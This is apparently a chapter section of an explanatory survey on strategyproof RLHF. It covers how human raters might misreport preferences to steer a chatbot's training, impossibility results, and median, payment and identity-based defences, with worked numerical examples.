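Raters who care how a chatbot behaves may gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can (Section 5). Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k raters compares n pairs of answers that the developer has chosen. A rater's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features. Raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model from Section 9, using their true weights unless they are strategic and expect false weights to produce a chatbot they like better. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected utility by using false weights, whatever the others do. The developer wants the chatbot with the highest average utility.

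### How a single rater can mislead the training

Suppose Ana cares only about candour and Ben only about warmth, and each gets one point of utility per unit. The chatbot can give a balanced answer, with 2 units of each, or a blunt answer, with 3 units of candour and no warmth. The developer estimates the weights each person puts on candour and warmth, then picks the answer with the higher estimated total utility.

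| | Balanced answer | Blunt answer | Developer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true utility | 2 | 3 | |
| Ben's true utility | 2 | 0 | |
| Total if both are honest | 4 | 3 | balanced |
| Total if Ana pretends to dislike warmth | 2 | 3 | blunt |

Ana lies by choosing the colder answer whenever two answers are equally candid. The developer then thinks each unit of warmth lowers her utility by a point, so the balanced answer seems worth nothing to her. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this example, with different units, to show that maximising total utility is not strategyproof. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help the worst-off rater, because Ana can pretend that the balanced answer would leave her worst off.

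The damage can be much greater. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dina each get one point per unit of candour, while Emil cares only about humour. One answer has 10 units of candour, and the other has 1 unit of humour and 9 bullet points that nobody cares about. The candid answer is worth 40 points in total and the other is worth 1. But if Emil pretends that each bullet point is worth 5 points to him, the second answer appears to be worth 45 and wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one such liar among any number of raters can destroy almost all the achievable welfare.

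Their proof lets the liar claim weights as large as everyone else's combined. A developer could prevent this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size. Emil's lie would then fail, but Ana's would still work, with the blunt answer winning by 2.12 to 2.

These methods estimate weights for each rater separately. Ordinary RLHF pools all the choices, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters can gain by exaggerating there too. Suppose five raters compare the same two answers many times, and Emil's preference is mild enough that he picks his favourite 73% of the time when he answers honestly. If he picks it every time instead, its share of all five raters' choices rises by about five percentage points, and a chatbot that reproduces those choices gives that answer more often by the same amount.

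If all raters already pick their preferred answer every time, nobody can exaggerate, and a false choice only helps the answer the rater likes less. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled RLHF is then strategyproof if training and use involve the same mix of choices. But this result applies to a chatbot that reproduces the raters' choice frequencies. Developers usually push the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers, which opens it to the same manipulation as the Borda count (Section 6).

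### Why the worst case is k times worse

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof RLHF method performs k times worse than the optimal chatbot in the worst case. With two raters, some combination of preferences leaves them with at most half the achievable average utility, and with 100 raters, at most 1%. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the limit applies even if the developer knows exactly what each rater has reported.

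The proof turns an election into a training problem. It uses one prompt and makes each candidate a possible answer with its own feature, so raters' weights can express any ranking. Each rater gets a utility of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule either has a dictator or can select at most two answers.

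Suppose there is a dictator whose second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite may be worth 1 in total, while the second choice is worth almost k. If the rule can select only two answers, both may be worth almost nothing to everyone.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, but they all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Always giving that compromise produces an average utility of 0.99. Giving a randomly picked rater's favourite is strategyproof, but produces an average of about 0.01. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed answers. The two-answer rules can't reliably find the compromise, because any of a large number of answers could be everyone's second choice.

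If no answer has negative utility for anyone, copying one of the k raters at random achieves at least 1/k of the best average utility, because each person gets their favourite with probability 1/k. The limit is therefore exact in that setting. But Wojtowicz and colleagues count random choice as zero, so a person's welfare can be negative. They prove that copying a random rater then guarantees no minimum share of the best achievable welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose.

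They also estimated the loss in the four datasets mentioned in Section 9. The majority's lead is the average gap, in percentage points, between the shares of people who prefer each option.

| What people chose between | Majority's average lead | Welfare lost by copying a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for a kidney | 66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 | 31.0% |
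| Outcomes of trolley problems | 41 | 41.8% |

The chatbot dataset has 2,387 raters, so the 1/k limit would allow a loss of more than 99.9%, far above the estimated 26%. A quarter of the achievable welfare is still a lot to lose to prevent lies that may be rare. The estimates also depend on comparing different people's utilities, which is hard to justify (see Section 9).

### How a median limits exaggeration

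Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own choices.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the choices leave plausible.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each rater and take the median weight on each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks.
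4. Judge each possible chatbot by the combination of medians that makes it look worst, and train the one that does best on this test.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration here for the same reason as in the ratings example in Section 5. Suppose five raters' weights on warmth are 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 1, so using either would make the chatbot warmer. If the last rater reports −10 instead, the mean falls to −1, which would make the chatbot colder, but the median is still 1. That rater could change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would make the chatbot even warmer.

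With several features, this protection works only if the developer can set each one independently, so that any available level of candour can go with any available level of warmth. In effect, the raters then take a separate majority vote on each feature, and the best chatbot has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one.

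If the features constrain one another, a rater may gain by lying about one feature to affect another. Suppose the developer can again offer only the balanced answer or the blunt answer.

| | Weight on candour | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0.8 |

With the median weights, the balanced answer scores 3.6 and the blunt one 3. Ana prefers the blunt answer, which gives her 6 points instead of 5.6. If she reports a weight of 0 on warmth, the median falls to 0, and the blunt answer wins 3 to 2. Many desirable features of real answers probably conflict like this, so the assumption is a serious limitation.

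### What "approximately strategyproof" guarantees

Even when the developer can set every feature independently, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate weights from noisy choices. Someone who slightly likes warmth may seem to dislike it by chance, and can reduce that risk by exaggerating. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to

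κ√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each person makes, and κ measures how poorly that person's comparisons cover the behaviour of possible chatbots. If someone never sees two answers that differ in warmth, their choices reveal nothing about their weight on it. The comparisons have to cover every chatbot that training could produce, because a lie could steer the developer towards any of them. Halving the maximum gain takes four times as many comparisons per person, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it.

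The remaining exaggeration does not harm the group, because a rater does best by keeping the correct sign on every weight, and overstating a weight's size can only help the developer identify its sign.

The guarantee on average welfare has two error terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). The second also depends on how well the comparisons cover the optimal chatbot. Increasing the group from 100 to 400 people halves the first term but quadruples the second, and each person would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. The method therefore works better with a panel whose members each make many comparisons than with a crowd whose members each make a few.

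The first error shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average weight as the group grows. The proof assumes this, but it is false when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of people have a weight of −1 on humour and 40% have a weight of 4, the average is 1 and the median is −1, however large the group. The method would remove as much humour as possible, although adding it would produce more total utility. The same conflict between a mild majority and an intense minority is why copying a random rater loses a lot of utility.

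The original version of the article contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how many comparisons would be enough in practice.

### Payments and track records

Payments can discourage lying while still letting training maximise total utility. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of fine-tuning a model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it values the answers it likes least.

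Their solution charges each group for the harm its participation causes the others. In Ana and Ben's original example, the developer would pick the balanced answer if Ana stayed away. If she takes part honestly, the developer still picks it, so she pays nothing and keeps her 2 points. If she lies, the blunt answer wins and Ben loses 2 points. She then gets 3 points but pays 2, so she ends up with 1 point instead of the 2 she would have kept by being honest.

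Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama 2, a Meta language model, with pairs of simulated groups. In one test, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. Without payments, a group could gain by overstating its size or exaggerating its preferences, but with them, honesty was the best strategy in every case tested. Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group, which may be practical for five hospitals but not for 500 members of the public. Reusing models saved during the main run takes less computation but weakens the guarantee.

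Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Payments also seem unfair in a public consultation, because richer people could more easily afford to influence the model.

A developer could instead pay the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes that reward honest answers even when nobody can check them. In output agreement, for example, people earn a bonus when their answers match. But the bonus has to be worth more to raters than influencing the model, and people with unusual views may earn more by guessing the popular answer.

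Another approach gives raters more weight as they prove accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2024 method of this kind by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan, in which raters give feedback repeatedly. Weighting by accuracy makes sense for factual questions, but when people disagree about values, the developer has no neutral way to measure accuracy. If the developer instead measures agreement with the majority or with its own staff, it will reduce the influence of sincere dissenters.

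| Method | Money | Identity | Repeated participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | none | one account per person, with answers linked to it | many comparisons, possibly in one session |
| Copying a random rater | none | one account per person | not needed |
| Charging for influence | participants pay | no group may pose as several | not needed |
| Bonuses for matching answers | developer pays | raters must not coordinate | not needed |
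| Weighting by past accuracy | not necessarily | the same account over time | essential |

### Lies, fake accounts and careless answers

None of these guarantees covers someone who opens several accounts. In the warmth example, two extra accounts that repeat the last rater's honest weight of −2 move the median from 1 to −1. Payments can fail too. If Ana tells the same lie from two accounts, the blunt answer would still win if either account were removed, so neither pays anything. A developer therefore needs to verify identities before choosing any of these rules.

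Careless answers are a different problem. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but inconsistent answers can also skew the data in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding a genuine opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Sincere raters can also share a bias, such as a taste for longer answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) points out that training does not separate the reasons for a rater's choice, so it can amplify such a taste as if it were a judgment of quality.

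Checks for carelessness can make strategic lying more effective. A rater who exaggerates chooses more consistently than an honest person with mild preferences, so removing inconsistent raters gives the exaggerator a larger share of the votes. Repeating questions catches people who click at random, but not someone who always follows the same false weights.

### Do real raters behave strategically?

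There is little evidence that raters act strategically in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but supports this with theory, not observations of raters. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) shows, only in simulations, that people could manipulate public rankings of chatbots. In one simulated attack, the manipulator adds votes only in the language where a favoured model does best. Every vote could be sincere, so a rule that only discourages false votes would not prevent the attack.

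Paid raters may have a stronger reason to please their employer than to steer the model. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Candidates who knew this could have improved their chances by giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A strategyproof training rule would not remove that motive, because it only ensures that raters can't get a chatbot they like better by lying.

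For a closed panel of paid or randomly selected raters, carelessness and pressure to agree therefore seem more urgent than strategic voting. Limiting each person's influence sacrifices little, while copying a random rater would give up a lot of welfare to prevent a problem that nobody has shown to be common. Organised groups can steer the model more easily on an open platform. Verifying that each person has only one account should come first there, because the median protects against exaggeration only while honest raters outnumber the accounts a campaign controls.
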